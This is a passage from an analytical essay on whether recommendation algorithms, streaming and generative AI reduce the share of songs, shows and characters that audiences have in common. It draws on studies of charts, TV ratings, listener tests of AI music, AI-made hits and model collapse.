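| Salganik and colleagues | Download counts against none | Not measured | Higher within each world |
| Hosanagar and colleagues | Recommendations against none | Higher | Higher |
| Lee and Hosanagar | Recommendations against none | No clear change | Higher |
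| Holtz and colleagues | Personalised list against popularity list | Lower | Lower |
| *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* | Current system against popularity ranking | Not measured | Lower |
| Aridor and colleagues | Improved system against older version | Not measured | Lower for the biggest hits |

People had more in common when they got recommendations than when they got none, and less in common when the recommendations were personalised than when they were popularity lists. Both results fit the model of two taste groups. But only two of the studies compared recommendations with none at all, and their data come from 2007 and 2013. The same comparison would be hard to run today on an app such as TikTok, where the feed is the main way to find anything.

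What each study measured also matters. Holtz and colleagues looked mainly at categories, Hosanagar and colleagues at artists, and Lee and Hosanagar at groups of products. As with the topics in the Washington Post experiment, people can share any of these without having a single work in common.

The Gini coefficient is a poor guide to audience overlap. If ten songs have equal numbers of plays, the coefficient is 0 and the overlap is 0.1. Adding 90 songs that nobody plays raises the coefficient to 0.9 but leaves the overlap at 0.1. A large number of unheard machine-made tracks would therefore make listening look far more unequal by this measure. Overlap can also change a lot while the coefficient barely does. In the Netflix estimates, switching to a popularity ranking raised the sum of squared shares by 42.5% but lowered the Gini coefficient by only 0.1%.

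### The "Filterworld" argument

The journalist Kyle Chayka argues in his book *Filterworld* (2024) that recommendation feeds have flattened culture. In his account, feeds promote work that holds many people's attention and is easy to take in, and creators learn to imitate whatever does well. One of his examples is a style of café, with similar furniture and lighting, that has appeared in cities around the world.

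Applied to audiences, the argument fits popularity lists and early recommenders better than current ones. In both the Music Lab and the retail experiment, attention concentrated on fewer items. But Spotify's personalised list made listeners differ more from one another than a popularity list did, and Netflix's recent improvements shifted plays away from the biggest hits. The best evidence that feeds flatten personal taste is that each Spotify user streamed a narrower range of categories, and that finding is uncertain.

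Chayka's main claim, though, is about the works themselves, and none of these experiments tested it. They varied what people saw from an existing catalogue, and most lasted only a few weeks, too short for musicians or film-makers to change what they produce. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommenders give producers more reason to invest in moderately popular titles, not just blockbusters. But a studio could respond by making many moderately popular films to the same formula. To test the claim, researchers would need to follow creators before and after a platform changed its ranking, and check whether those who depended most on the platform began to make more similar work.

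The cafés are also an example of content converging without audiences overlapping, since a customer in Seoul and a customer in Lisbon have been to similar cafés but not the same one.

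## What streaming did to national and group tastes

The experiments on feeds mostly lasted weeks, but cheap recording, downloads and streaming have been changing music and television for more than twenty years. They are the nearest precedent for generative AI because they also cut the cost of making and distributing a work. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) report in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* that the number of new music releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, even though worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by 70% after 1999. They estimate that the cost of releasing a song would have to fall from roughly $1,800 to $19 to cause such an increase. By 2023, streaming services were adding about 100,000 songs a day, not many more than the number of AI tracks Deezer now receives daily.

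### Charts in different countries

National music charts grew further apart in the first years of mass streaming, although the low cost of sending songs abroad might have been expected to fill every country's charts with hits from the biggest markets. Bello and Garcia (2021), in *Cultural Divergence in popular music*, compared Spotify's daily top 200 in 39 countries from January 2017 to June 2020. The number of different songs on these charts could range from 200, if every country had the same chart, to 7,800, if no two countries had a song in common. It rose until the end of 2019 and then levelled off. The songs also became less alike in features such as tempo, loudness and energy.

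Their main index is the average acoustic distance between the songs in two randomly chosen chart places. It resembles Leinster and Cobbold's sum but uses distance instead of similarity and chart places instead of listeners. It doesn't measure audience overlap, because a song at number 200 in a small country counts as much as the most popular song in the United States.

Bello and Garcia also counted the songs that groups of two to twenty countries had in common. These numbers fell for groups of every size, and slightly faster for the larger groups, so worldwide hits became rarer. The charts formed three clusters: most Western countries, Spain with Latin America, and Asia with Brazil. Countries within a cluster became more alike, while the clusters moved away from each other.

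Spotify made its playlists more personalised in 2019, which could have caused some of the divergence. But the number of different songs in the charts of iTunes, Apple's download shop, also rose, and kept rising after it had levelled off on Spotify. The two services may influence each other, so the iTunes data are only a partial check.

Spotify's own researchers found a growing preference for local artists over a longer period. Way, Garcia-Gathright and Cramer (2020), in *Local Trends in Global Music Streaming*, analysed more than three trillion streams from 2014 to 2019. They used a gravity model, which economists devised for trade between countries:

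streams of country A's music in country B = constant × (size of A × size of B) / distance

The model also includes one multiplier for countries that share a language and another for home bias, the extra listening to a country's own music that size, distance and language don't explain. In the 51 countries where Spotify operated throughout the study period, the home bias multiplier rose from about 14 to about 19 (assuming the model uses natural logarithms, as such models usually do). Earlier research on downloads had found home bias falling.

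The rise in home bias could have come from a change in who used Spotify, since people who joined late tended to play more local music than early adopters. Way and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for people who joined in each year from 2014 to 2017, and home bias rose in every group. They could not tell whether listeners' tastes had changed or local musicians had started making more of what people at home wanted to hear.

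In *‘Glocalisation’ of Music Streaming within and across Europe*, Page and Dalla Riva (2023) examined domestic artists' share of the year's ten biggest songs in ten European countries. (Page is a former chief economist of Spotify.) Between 2012 and 2022, that share rose from 10% to 70% in Poland and from 30% to 70% in Italy. It reached or matched its peak in 2022 in eight of the ten countries, but these include Ireland, where it was zero in all three years they examined. A single song changes the share by ten percentage points, so one popular album can distort the comparison. Domestic artists were also much less prominent in the top 100 than in the top ten, and American artists held the second-largest number of places in eight of the ten countries.

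Later figures are mixed. *Big European countries are the winners in the latest music 'glocalisation' trends*, a 2024 update by the same two researchers, found that eight of Germany's ten most-streamed artists in 2023 were German, but that British acts held only three of the top ten places in the United Kingdom. *The Sound of Diversity* (Cuntz, Muscarnera and Sahli, 2025), a short study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, used iTunes charts from 17 countries between 2013 and 2022. Local music gained in Japan, Italy, Germany and South Africa, and lost ground in six countries, including Brazil, Spain and the United Kingdom. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland had begun to lose earlier gains. Downloads were a shrinking part of the market in those years, so iTunes buyers may not represent most listeners.

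Charts can diverge between countries even where local artists have fewer hits. In Spain, artists from Spanish-speaking countries made 60% of the ten biggest songs in 2012 and 90% in 2022, but most of those artists in 2022 were Latin American. Spain's chart became less like Germany's without becoming more local, which fits the clusters that Bello and Garcia found.

Local artists can succeed at home with styles from abroad. All six French songs in France's top ten for 2022 were rap, and Page and Dalla Riva note that Polish artists dominate Poland's charts with styles that came from the United States. Listeners in Paris and Warsaw may therefore hear similar kinds of music but few of the same songs.

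Streaming probably reduced broadcasters' influence on what people listen to. In 2022, none of the 100 songs that German radio played most was German, while German artists made almost half of the 100 most-streamed songs. Neither figure shows whether two Germans had more songs in common than before. The German share could be the same whether half the country knew one German hit or each listener followed a different German act.

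### Better songs from more attempts

Bello and Garcia doubt that tastes changed fast enough to explain the divergence. They suggest the larger supply of songs let people in each country follow tastes they already had. Their explanation draws on Aguiar and Waldfogel, who argue that cheap production can also make the best available songs better.

Aguiar and Waldfogel assume that a record label estimates how much a song will earn and releases it if the estimate exceeds the cost. If labels could predict sales perfectly, a fall in costs would add only songs that sell worse than every existing release. In practice, labels predict badly. Aguiar and Waldfogel's own forecasts, which used information such as an artist's past sales and record label, explained only about a third of the variation in songs' appeal. Some of the songs that labels once turned down would therefore have been hits.

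To estimate the benefit, they compared the songs on sale in the United States in 2011 with two smaller catalogues. One left out the two-thirds of that year's releases that had seemed least promising in advance, and the other left out the two-thirds that sold worst. The missing songs were worth $10.1 million to consumers in the first case and $0.5 million in the second, a ratio of nearly 20. The ratio shrinks as prediction improves, and was about 7.6 when they assumed that predictions explained 43% of the variation.

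The logic is that of taking the best of several random draws. Suppose each song's quality follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the average. The best of ten songs will be about 1.5 above average and the best of a thousand about 3.2. But if the songs resemble each other, their qualities tend to be high or low together, and extra attempts help less. Let ρ be the correlation between the qualities of any two songs. Then

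expected quality of the best song = √(1 − ρ) × expected best of the same number of independent songs

| Number of songs | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.02 |

If the quality of songs is correlated at 0.9, the best of a thousand is only about as good as the best of four independent songs. This is the main reason to doubt that a flood of machine-made songs will bring the same benefit as the earlier increase in human-made ones. The musicians who gained access to cheap recording had different teachers, towns and record collections, while millions of people now make songs with a few models. How strongly the quality of those songs is correlated is unknown, and embedding similarity is a poor measure of this because two songs with the same chords and tempo can differ greatly in quality.

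The gain also depends on somebody finding the best song. A listener who samples ten of a thousand independent songs can expect the best of them to score 1.54, however good the other 990 are. Aguiar and Waldfogel point out that independent labels and new artists took a growing share of best-sellers as releases multiplied, which suggests that listeners did find good songs among them. Listeners are less likely to find machine-made songs on services that keep them out of recommendations.

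Another weakness is that Aguiar and Waldfogel infer a song's appeal from its sales. The Music Lab experiment showed that early luck can decide which of several good songs becomes a hit. If luck explains much of the unpredictability in sales, some surprise hits were no better than the songs they beat, and extra releases bring less benefit than Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate.

### Telling groups apart by what they watch

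More choice could also divide people within a country, if rich and poor or liberals and conservatives each settle on different programmes. *Coming apart?* (Bertrand and Kamenica, 2020) tests this by measuring how well a computer can guess which group an American belongs to from the media they use.

The study used yearly surveys in which 15,000 to 22,000 adults answered about a thousand yes-or-no questions on films, television programmes and magazines. Each year's sample had equal numbers of people from two groups, such as the top and bottom quarters by household income. Three machine-learning methods were trained on 70% of the sample and then combined to predict which group each of the remaining people belonged to. Because the groups were the same size, chance alone would give 50% correct predictions, while entirely separate habits would give 100%.

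In 1998, the film that best predicted income was *Jerry Maguire*. Guessing that anyone who had seen it was rich, and that everyone else was poor, was right 58.7% of the time. The best possible success rate for a single question is 50% plus half the gap between the groups, so the proportion who had seen the film was about 17 percentage points higher among the rich. Using all the questions, the computer guessed income correctly about 80% of the time.

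That figure barely changed between 1998 and 2011, the years with data on all three kinds of media. There was also no clear trend by education, gender or race, although white and non-white Americans' television habits became slightly less alike while their film and magazine habits became slightly more alike. Liberals and conservatives diverged in their social attitudes over four decades, but not in their media habits. The titles that best distinguished groups kept changing. Watching golf's US Open was the best television clue to high income in 1992, and in 2016 it was watching American football.

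Bertrand and Kamenica give a reason why more choice need not separate groups. With one television channel, everybody must watch the same thing. With two, each may cater to a different group. But with thousands, people can follow personal interests that have little to do with income or education, so it may become harder to guess people's group from what they watch.

However, the test can miss a large loss of shared viewing, because individuals can have less in common even when the distance between groups stays the same. Suppose there are two programmes, and 80% of rich people watch the first while 80% of poor people watch the second. A computer guessing whether someone is rich or poor from what they watched would be right 80% of the time, and there would be a 50% chance that two people picked at random had watched the same programme. If each programme were replaced with a hundred equally popular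 ones that attracted the same mix of rich and poor, the computer would still be right 80% of the time, but the chance of a match would fall to 0.5%.

The survey's coverage also limits the conclusion. It had too few questions about radio and newspapers for Bertrand and Kamenica to use, and its television data end in 2016, before short-video feeds became a large part of many people's viewing.

### Mass television audiences

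Audience figures for single broadcasts measure shared viewing more directly. The final episode of the comedy *M\*A\*S\*H* drew about 106 million Americans in February 1983. It came eleventh in Fortune's (2024) list of the most-watched live broadcasts in the United States, behind ten Super Bowls, the annual final of American football. No scripted programme drew a larger audience in the following four decades.

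The largest audience for a single broadcast has grown, but only for sport. Nielsen's *l'audience finale du Super Bowl LX atteint 125* (2026) gives a final average of 125.6 million viewers for Super Bowl LX on 8 February 2026. The table compares it with the finales of *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Game of Thrones*, one of the biggest drama series of the past decade. HBO counted 19.3 million viewers for the *Game of Thrones* finale on the night, including replays and streaming.

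| Broadcast | Viewers | Share of the US population | Chance that two random Americans both watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M\*A\*S\*H* finale, 1983 | 106 million | 45% | 20% |
| *Game of Thrones* finale, 2019 | 19 million | 6% | Less than 1% |
| Super Bowl LX, 2026 | 126 million | 37% | 14% |

The comparison favours recent broadcasts because Nielsen, which measures American television audiences, has changed how it counts viewers. *Super Bowl LIX averages record audience of 127.7 million viewers* reports that in 2025 Nielsen extended its count of people watching in bars and other places outside the home from 65% of the country to every state except Alaska and Hawaii. In September 2025 it also began combining its panel of households with data from devices such as smart televisions.

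According to Nielsen (2026), 39.7% of homes watched Super Bowl LX, which was 80% of the homes that had a television on at the time. For the *M\*A\*S\*H* finale in 1983, the figures were about 60% and 77%. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that about 78% of homes had a television on in 1983, compared with about 50% in 2026. The Super Bowl still attracts most of the homes that are watching television, but far fewer homes seem to be watching on a given evening.

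Drama has lost more of its simultaneous audience than sport, partly because people can watch it later without missing much. Figures for a single night therefore understate how many people eventually see a popular series, and people who watch at different times can still end up seeing the same series within a few weeks. Even so, catch-up viewing over several weeks would have to add well over 100 million people to the *Game of Thrones* figure to match the proportion of Americans who saw the end of *M\*A\*S\*H*.

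Some music still reaches an audience that large. Bad Bunny, a Puerto Rican singer who records in Spanish, performed at half-time of Super Bowl LX to an average of 128.2 million viewers, according to Nielsen's first count. In 2022 he was among the Latin American acts that dominated Spain's charts.

### Music before generative AI

The sound of hit songs was already changing before AI tools arrived. *Does digitization lead to the homogenization of cultural content?* examined weekly charts in ten countries from 1990 to 2015. Hits became more alike acoustically while iTunes and then YouTube were the new ways to get music, and more varied once streaming services such as Spotify appeared. Bello and Garcia's data, which start in 2017, show variety still rising until 2020. Even then, artists in national top tens sounded more like each other than artists lower in the charts did, possibly because a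 certain sound helps artists reach the top.

The evidence on lyrics is more one-sided. Parada-Cabaleiro, Mayerl and colleagues analysed more than 350,000 English-language songs from 1970 to 2020 and concluded in 2024 that lyrics had become simpler and more repetitive. That doesn't quite mean that their content has converged, since two songs can each repeat a short chorus about different things. But simple, repetitive lyrics are easier for both people and models to imitate.

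Most long-run studies of music rely on charts, and hits may not represent everything that musicians record. Earlier research on Billboard hits had linked musical diversity to the structure of the record industry, but Negro, Kovács and Carroll (2022), in *Bustin’ Out*, found that these links did not hold in a wider set of recordings. Hits are the right sample for studying what most people hear, but they provide little evidence about a catalogue full of unheard uploads.

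These earlier trends make it harder to measure what AI has done. If lyrics were already becoming more repetitive by 2020, a further rise in repetition after 2022 could come from the same causes, such as artists trying to hold listeners' attention on streaming services. A convincing study would compare the rise with the earlier trend and check whether repetition increased faster in the genres where musicians adopted AI tools first.

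## Media generated for a single viewer

A song, picture or video that a generative model makes for one person adds nothing to audience overlap unless that person shares it. How far overlap falls therefore depends on how much of their time people spend on such works.

### How personal works reduce overlap

Suppose everyone spends a share g of their listening or viewing time on works unique to them and divides the rest among common works in the same proportions as before. Two people can match only if both are consuming a common work, and the chance of that is (1 − g) × (1 − g). If the overlap among the common works alone is O, then

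overlap = (1 − g)² × O

The table applies this to the three television channels from the earlier example, which had an overlap of 0.38.

| Share of time on personal works (g) | (1 − g)² | Audience overlap | Effective number of works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0038 | 263 |

If people spend a tenth of their time on personal works, overlap falls by 19%, because two people can't match when either one chooses a personal work. The formula depends only on the average of g, so it holds even if people behave differently. If half the population watched only personal works and the other half watched none, overall overlap would fall to a quarter of its old level, but overlap within the second half would stay at 0.38.

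The formula assumes that personal works replace popular and obscure works in equal proportion. Suppose ten hit songs each take 5% of listening and the other half is spread over so many obscure songs that they add almost nothing to overlap. Overlap is then 0.025. If personal songs come to make up half of all listening but replace only obscure songs, overlap stays at 0.025. If they replace everything evenly, it falls to about 0.006, and if they replace only the hits, it falls almost to zero. A generator that people use for background music while they study or drive probably comes closest to replacing only obscure songs.

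Personal works may also add to people's viewing without replacing any of it. Someone who watches two hours of common programmes a day and adds two hours of personal video has a g of 0.5, but can still discuss all the same programmes with friends.

### What people can generate in late 2026

Personal songs are already easy to make. In Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?*, Deni Ellis Béchard writes that Suno produced a 1960s-style folk-rock protest song for him in seconds. He doubted he could have told it from a human recording if he had heard it in a café. Suno has since released models built on a major record label's catalogue, according to a Rolling Stone article cited in *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (2026).

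Films and series made for one viewer are much less developed, and no service seems to have won a mass audience for them. Popular video generators such as Kling, owned by the Chinese company Kuaishou, mostly make clips that someone still has to plan and edit together. In 2025 Mark Lawrence Garilao, a student in the Philippines, spent one or two hours on each short cartoon about a kitten and its father, according to Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*. He made the characters with ChatGPT, animated them with Kling and edited them in other software.

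For most people, g is therefore probably close to zero, even in music. Nobody has measured it, because Deezer and Apple's figures, which show tiny shares of AI streams, leave out what people play inside Suno's app.

### Why people choose what others know

The economist Moshe Adler's 1985 model, which he restates in *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005), suggests why people might keep choosing shared works even if personalised ones were free and just as good. It assumes that people enjoy an artist more the more they know about them, and that they learn by hearing the artist's work, discussing it with friends and reading about it. Discussion partners and press coverage are easier to find for a popular artist, so people prefer artists whom others already follow.

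In the model, several artists are equally talented, and consumers at first choose among them at random. One gets slightly more followers by chance, which makes that artist a better choice for everyone else, and the lead grows until the artist is a star. The economist Sherwin Rosen had argued instead that stars are more talented, though often only slightly, and that recordings let the best performer serve the whole market.

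In Rosen's theory, an artist as good as the star can win the audience by charging a little less. In Adler's, a lower price isn't enough, because a cheaper artist doesn't come with other fans to talk to. If Adler is right, a generator that makes songs as good as a star's at almost no cost would not necessarily draw listeners away. Adler also notes that if every consumer followed a different artist, "there would be no common culture".

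A listener can still learn about personal music by playing it often, but can't read about it or find anyone else who knows it. In a simple extension of Adler's model, suppose a personal song gives a listener 1 extra point of enjoyment because it fits their taste better, while a common song gives 4 points multiplied by the share of their friends who know it. The common song is the better choice if more than a quarter of their friends know it. A hit that 60% of friends know gives 2.4 points, so the listener chooses it, but one that only 20% know gives 0.8 points, so the listener chooses the personal song. If generators improve until the better fit is worth 2 points, the threshold rises to half.

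In this version, common works hold their audience for a while and then lose it quickly. Each person who leaves makes the common song less valuable to those who remain, so people could keep leaving even if the generators stopped improving. The numbers are invented, and real friends' tastes differ, but the example shows that the wish to have something to talk about keeps people choosing common works only while enough others do.

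Evidence for Adler's snowball is stronger than evidence for his explanation of it. The best support cited in *Superstars*, a handbook entry by Schulze, is Chung and Cox's study of gold records won between 1958 and 1989. Of the performers who won any, about half won exactly one, a sixth won two and a twelfth won three. The same pattern appears if each buyer usually picks a record with a probability proportional to its past sales and occasionally picks one that nobody has bought. This process is close to the feed with α = 1 in the earlier model, and it doesn't require performers to differ in talent. Schulze points out that other processes could produce the same pattern, such as a preference for quality combined with varied tastes. The Music Lab also found snowballing, but its participants couldn't discuss the songs, so conversation can't have been the cause there.

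### The rise and closure of Sora

OpenAI launched its Sora app with a new video model on 30 September 2025 (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Users could generate short videos, put themselves in them, and share them in a feed. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that the app topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. But new downloads fell by 32% between November and December, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), and Axios puts the fall at 45% by January. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and it has been unavailable since 26 April.

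Sora's closure is weaker evidence of low demand than it seems. OpenAI wanted the computing power for other work, and falling downloads don't show how many existing users stayed. In March, Sora still had 4.7 million monthly users, while Kling had 7.8 million, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). By October 2026, OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

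Sora was a social network, so it did not test video made for a single viewer. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spent time on TikTok to learn how to build Sora. Meta tried something similar with Vibes, a feed of AI videos that opened in autumn 2025. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) asked whether the TikTok format could work "when nearly everyone involved is a bot".

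AI video has done better as a tool for reaching audiences on other platforms. Garilao made his kitten clips with Kling but posted them on YouTube, where they had nearly 500 million views by August 2025. CapCut, a video editor with more than 800 million monthly users, offers AI effects and automatic subtitles. *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, an article by the Chinese company Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技), argues that people use CapCut to edit videos, not because it has AI. Garilao's success on YouTube fits Adler's account, since clips there can find viewers who already know the characters. But people may simply have tired of Sora as the novelty wore off, and its download figures are consistent with both explanations.

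### Whether listeners can hear the difference

People may also stay with common works because they associate them with someone they are attached to. Béchard learned Buffalo Springfield's "For What It's Worth" at 17 from his stepfather, who had first heard it on the radio at nine. He still notices it in coffee shops because of that story. A song newly generated with Suno has no such history.

People who want music made by humans usually can't identify it by listening. In the 2025 Ipsos poll for Deezer, 9,000 people in eight countries heard three clips and said whether each was fully AI-generated. Wendel reports that 97% failed. The clips were two AI-generated rock samples and an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

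Only 3% of participants got all three clips right, which is worse than the 12.5% expected from tossing a coin for each clip. Many may have assumed that the music was made by humans. If listeners had an 80% chance of calling each clip human, whether or not it was, the chance of three correct answers would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%. The test used only one set of clips, so it can't show how well people would do with other songs.

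A more careful experiment found that listeners have some ability to identify AI music when they can compare similar songs. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired Suno songs that users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent human artists, and analysed answers from 308 listeners. When listeners picked one song of a pair as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, no better than chance, and 66% of the time for pairs that sounded alike. They picked one in only 57% of their answers. In the rest they said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell, all of which were wrong, so only about a third of all answers were correct.

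How often listeners recognise AI-generated songs also depends on the generator. In *SONICS* (2024), listeners recognised 82% of songs from one version of Suno but only 23% from a version of its rival Udio. The songs Figueiredo and colleagues used date from February 2025 or earlier, and today's songs are probably harder to recognise.

### Whether believing in a human composer matters

People who can't tell AI work from human work may still care which it is. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit unlabelled works they like to humans, whether or not a human made them. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners rated 76 AI songs without knowing their origin, and the songs that sounded more human also produced stronger feelings of sublimity. People may like a work more because they believe a person made it, or they may assume a person made it because they like it.

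Wu and Holmes (2026) separated these explanations by assigning the labels themselves in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*. They played eight one-minute piano clips to 300 Americans. Four were by classical composers, and the software AIVA composed the other four using those pieces as models. Each clip was labelled "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", and the label was false half the time. Participants then said whether they had imagined a story while listening, and how engaging it was.

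Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the clips labelled human and 50% of those labelled AI. Their engagement averaged 3.42 and 3.23 respectively on a six-point scale, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Whether a person or AI had actually composed the clip made no clear difference. The label therefore has a small effect on how people listen.

The experiment probably understates how much a human artist matters, because the "human" label didn't identify a particular artist. The participants heard unfamiliar, synthesised clips once, whereas a fan may have followed a singer for years. Labels may also have a stronger effect on willingness to pay than on imagination. Music Business Worldwide describes a working paper by the economists Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, in which people were willing to pay less for AI music once they knew its origin, with pop listeners accounting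 for most of the fall.

These experiments compare AI works with human ones, but they don't compare works made for one person with works that many people share. An AI label would put people off a public AI hit as much as a personal song, and perhaps more, since someone who requested a song can feel that they made it. The Suno users on Reddit who said they had mostly given up Spotify for their own output seem to feel that way.

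### AI singers in the charts

Machine-made work can also reach a large shared audience. In November 2026 a rock ballad by Meomure, a singer who doesn't exist, reached number one on the Top 100 of Melon, a large South Korean music service. It was the first song with an AI-generated melody and voice to do so, according to The Korea Daily's *AI music* (2026). People first used the song as background music for short videos on Instagram and YouTube. It then topped YouTube's daily chart of popular music videos and climbed the main music charts. Deezer's and Spotify's limits on recommending AI music don't cover songs that spread through short videos on other platforms.

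On 29 November Meomure won the television music show *Inkigayo* against two idol groups. The song got 4,883 of its 4,997 points from streaming and one from the viewers' advance vote, according to the Korea Daily's *AI musician Meomure* (2026). Many people had evidently heard it, but hardly any cared enough about the singer to vote. Idol groups have organised fan clubs that vote in large numbers, so the single point may partly reflect the lack of such a club.

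Two experienced composers make Meomure's songs with AI assistance. They write the lyrics, generate melodies with Suno, rework the promising parts in music software and feed them back into Suno. For the single they released on 26 November, people also recorded guitars, basses and backing vocals, and the work took about a month.

The clearest American case, "Rubberz" by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, also has people behind it. The song reached number 58 on Billboard's Hot 100 in the summer of 2026. He and his producer denied that AI had generated it, but another producer showed how easily the song generator Treblo could imitate its vocals, and Treblo's own detection tool rated the track "Very likely Treblo", as reported in Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026). Listeners who knew the rapper could already associate the song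 with an artist, so its success doesn't show that an AI song can become popular without one.

### Italian brainrot

"Italian brainrot" is a set of absurd AI-generated characters that spread through TikTok in early 2025. They include Tralalero Tralala, a shark in Nike trainers, and Ballerina Cappuccina, a dancer with a coffee cup for a head. Most have Italian-sounding names, and a synthetic voice tells their stories in Italian.

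Tung Tung Tung Sahur, one of the best-known AI-generated characters, is Indonesian. In February 2025 a TikTok user called Noxa asked OpenAI's image generator to draw a drum with a face and legs. He meant the wooden drum used to wake people for sahur, the meal before dawn during Ramadan. After several more prompts, he posted his favourite picture in a video, with a narrated story about a creature that visits anyone who ignores three calls to the meal. The narration ended with a request to share the video with friends.

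Within about a year the characters had spread beyond the feeds. Italian newsstands sold trading cards of them, Panini published a sticker album, and the game *Fortnite* added two of them as costumes. Viktor Orbán, while prime minister of Hungary, posted a video of Tung Tung Tung Sahur dancing in a government meeting. The characters became a shared reference point because children in several countries could recognise them and expect other children to know them too.

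Copying probably explains most of the characters' spread. Each has a fixed look, a name and a chant, so anyone with an image generator could make a new episode that viewers would recognise at once. Fans gave the characters marriages, affairs and sisters, and every new video also advertised the old ones. The lack of a clear owner also helped, since in many countries a picture made by AI may not qualify for copyright. Noxa's agency disputes this, and a claim over Tung Tung Tung Sahur led the Roblox game *Steal a Brainrot* to remove him for about two months in 2025.

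Feeds and advertising money rewarded the copying. Garilao earned $9,000 from his YouTube channel in May 2025, his best month, which he attributed partly to putting brainrot characters in his kitten videos. A creator who can generate any character therefore has a reason to use one that viewers already know. Adler's snowball effect then applies to creators as well as audiences, since both choose what is already popular.

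These examples are all successes, so they don't show how often machine-made work becomes widely known. Image generators have produced a vast number of other creatures that nobody remembers. Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million on Spotify* reports Kapwing's estimate that even the ten biggest AI music acts have earned only $6.1 million between them on Spotify and YouTube.

The overlap formula counts works, so it does not measure how often people see the same characters. Suppose everybody watches only clips that nobody else sees, but a third of each person's clips feature Tung Tung Tung Sahur. The overlap in clips is zero, while the chance that two people are both watching a clip about him is 1/9, or 11%. Personal media could therefore reduce shared works much more than shared characters.

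A deal between Disney and OpenAI would have licensed more than 200 Disney characters for use in Sora's videos, so two friends could each have had a different story about the same character. Disney would also have invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal ended when the app shut down, and Axios reports that no money changed hands.

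## How models and people learn from machine-made work

Machine-made work can influence later work in two ways. Developers train new models on text, images and sound that earlier models produced, and people who read or use machine-made work may pick up its patterns. Either could make an initial loss of variety grow over time.

### How rare material disappears

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe model collapse, the result of training each model on the output of the one before. Rare material disappears first. Later, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

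Chance alone can remove rare material. Suppose a collection holds 100 ballads, one of which uses a harp. A model that learns the frequencies perfectly writes 100 new ballads, each with a 1% chance of using a harp, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them has a harp is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, no later model writes a harp ballad. By the same calculation, a style with 5% of the ballads has only a 0.6% chance of dropping out at this step. If the copying continues long enough, only one style remains, and the chance that it is the harp ballad is 1%, its original share.

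Larger samples slow the average loss of variety. The chance that two random ballads differ in style falls by an average of 1% per generation when each model learns from 100 ballads, and by 0.0001% when it learns from a million. But a style that appears only once in the million still has a 37% chance of disappearing in the next generation and about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, a small one from Meta that they tuned on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue short passages from the articles, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Over the generations, the models produced more text that the first model would have rated very likely, but also some that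 it would never have produced. When each training set included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

The team generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the narrowing because it looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random.

### Adding to human data or replacing it

The harp ballad disappears only because each model is trained without any of the data used to train earlier ones. On the web, old work mostly stays available when new work arrives. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when machine-made data is added to human data instead of replacing it.

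Errors build up less when each model learns from all earlier work than when it learns only from the previous model's output. Suppose the tempos of ballads have a standard deviation of 20 beats per minute, so the average of 100 ballads is typically off by about 2. If each model learns only from its predecessor's 100 ballads, these errors add up, and after 100 generations the average is typically off by about 20. If each model learns from every ballad so far, each new batch is a smaller share of the collection, and the typical error levels off at about 2.6.

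Accumulation protects averages better than rare work. After 99 batches of machine-made ballads, the human ones make up 1% of the collection. The harp ballad remains, but if no model has produced another, it is now one work in 10,000.

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the alarm about model collapse comes from unrealistic set-ups and loose definitions. They found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. Two teams disagreed about the same results from an image generator, whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other denied it because the error had stopped rising. In Shumailov and colleagues' own language test, the error also levelled off, at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

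Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that developers could train trillions of models on today's quantity of text before variety disappeared completely. They still expect models to lose rare material, but can't say how much or how fast. They also note that research on accumulation has addressed average error, not rare material. Their argument that future models won't become useless is therefore strong, but it offers little reassurance about unusual songs or dialects.

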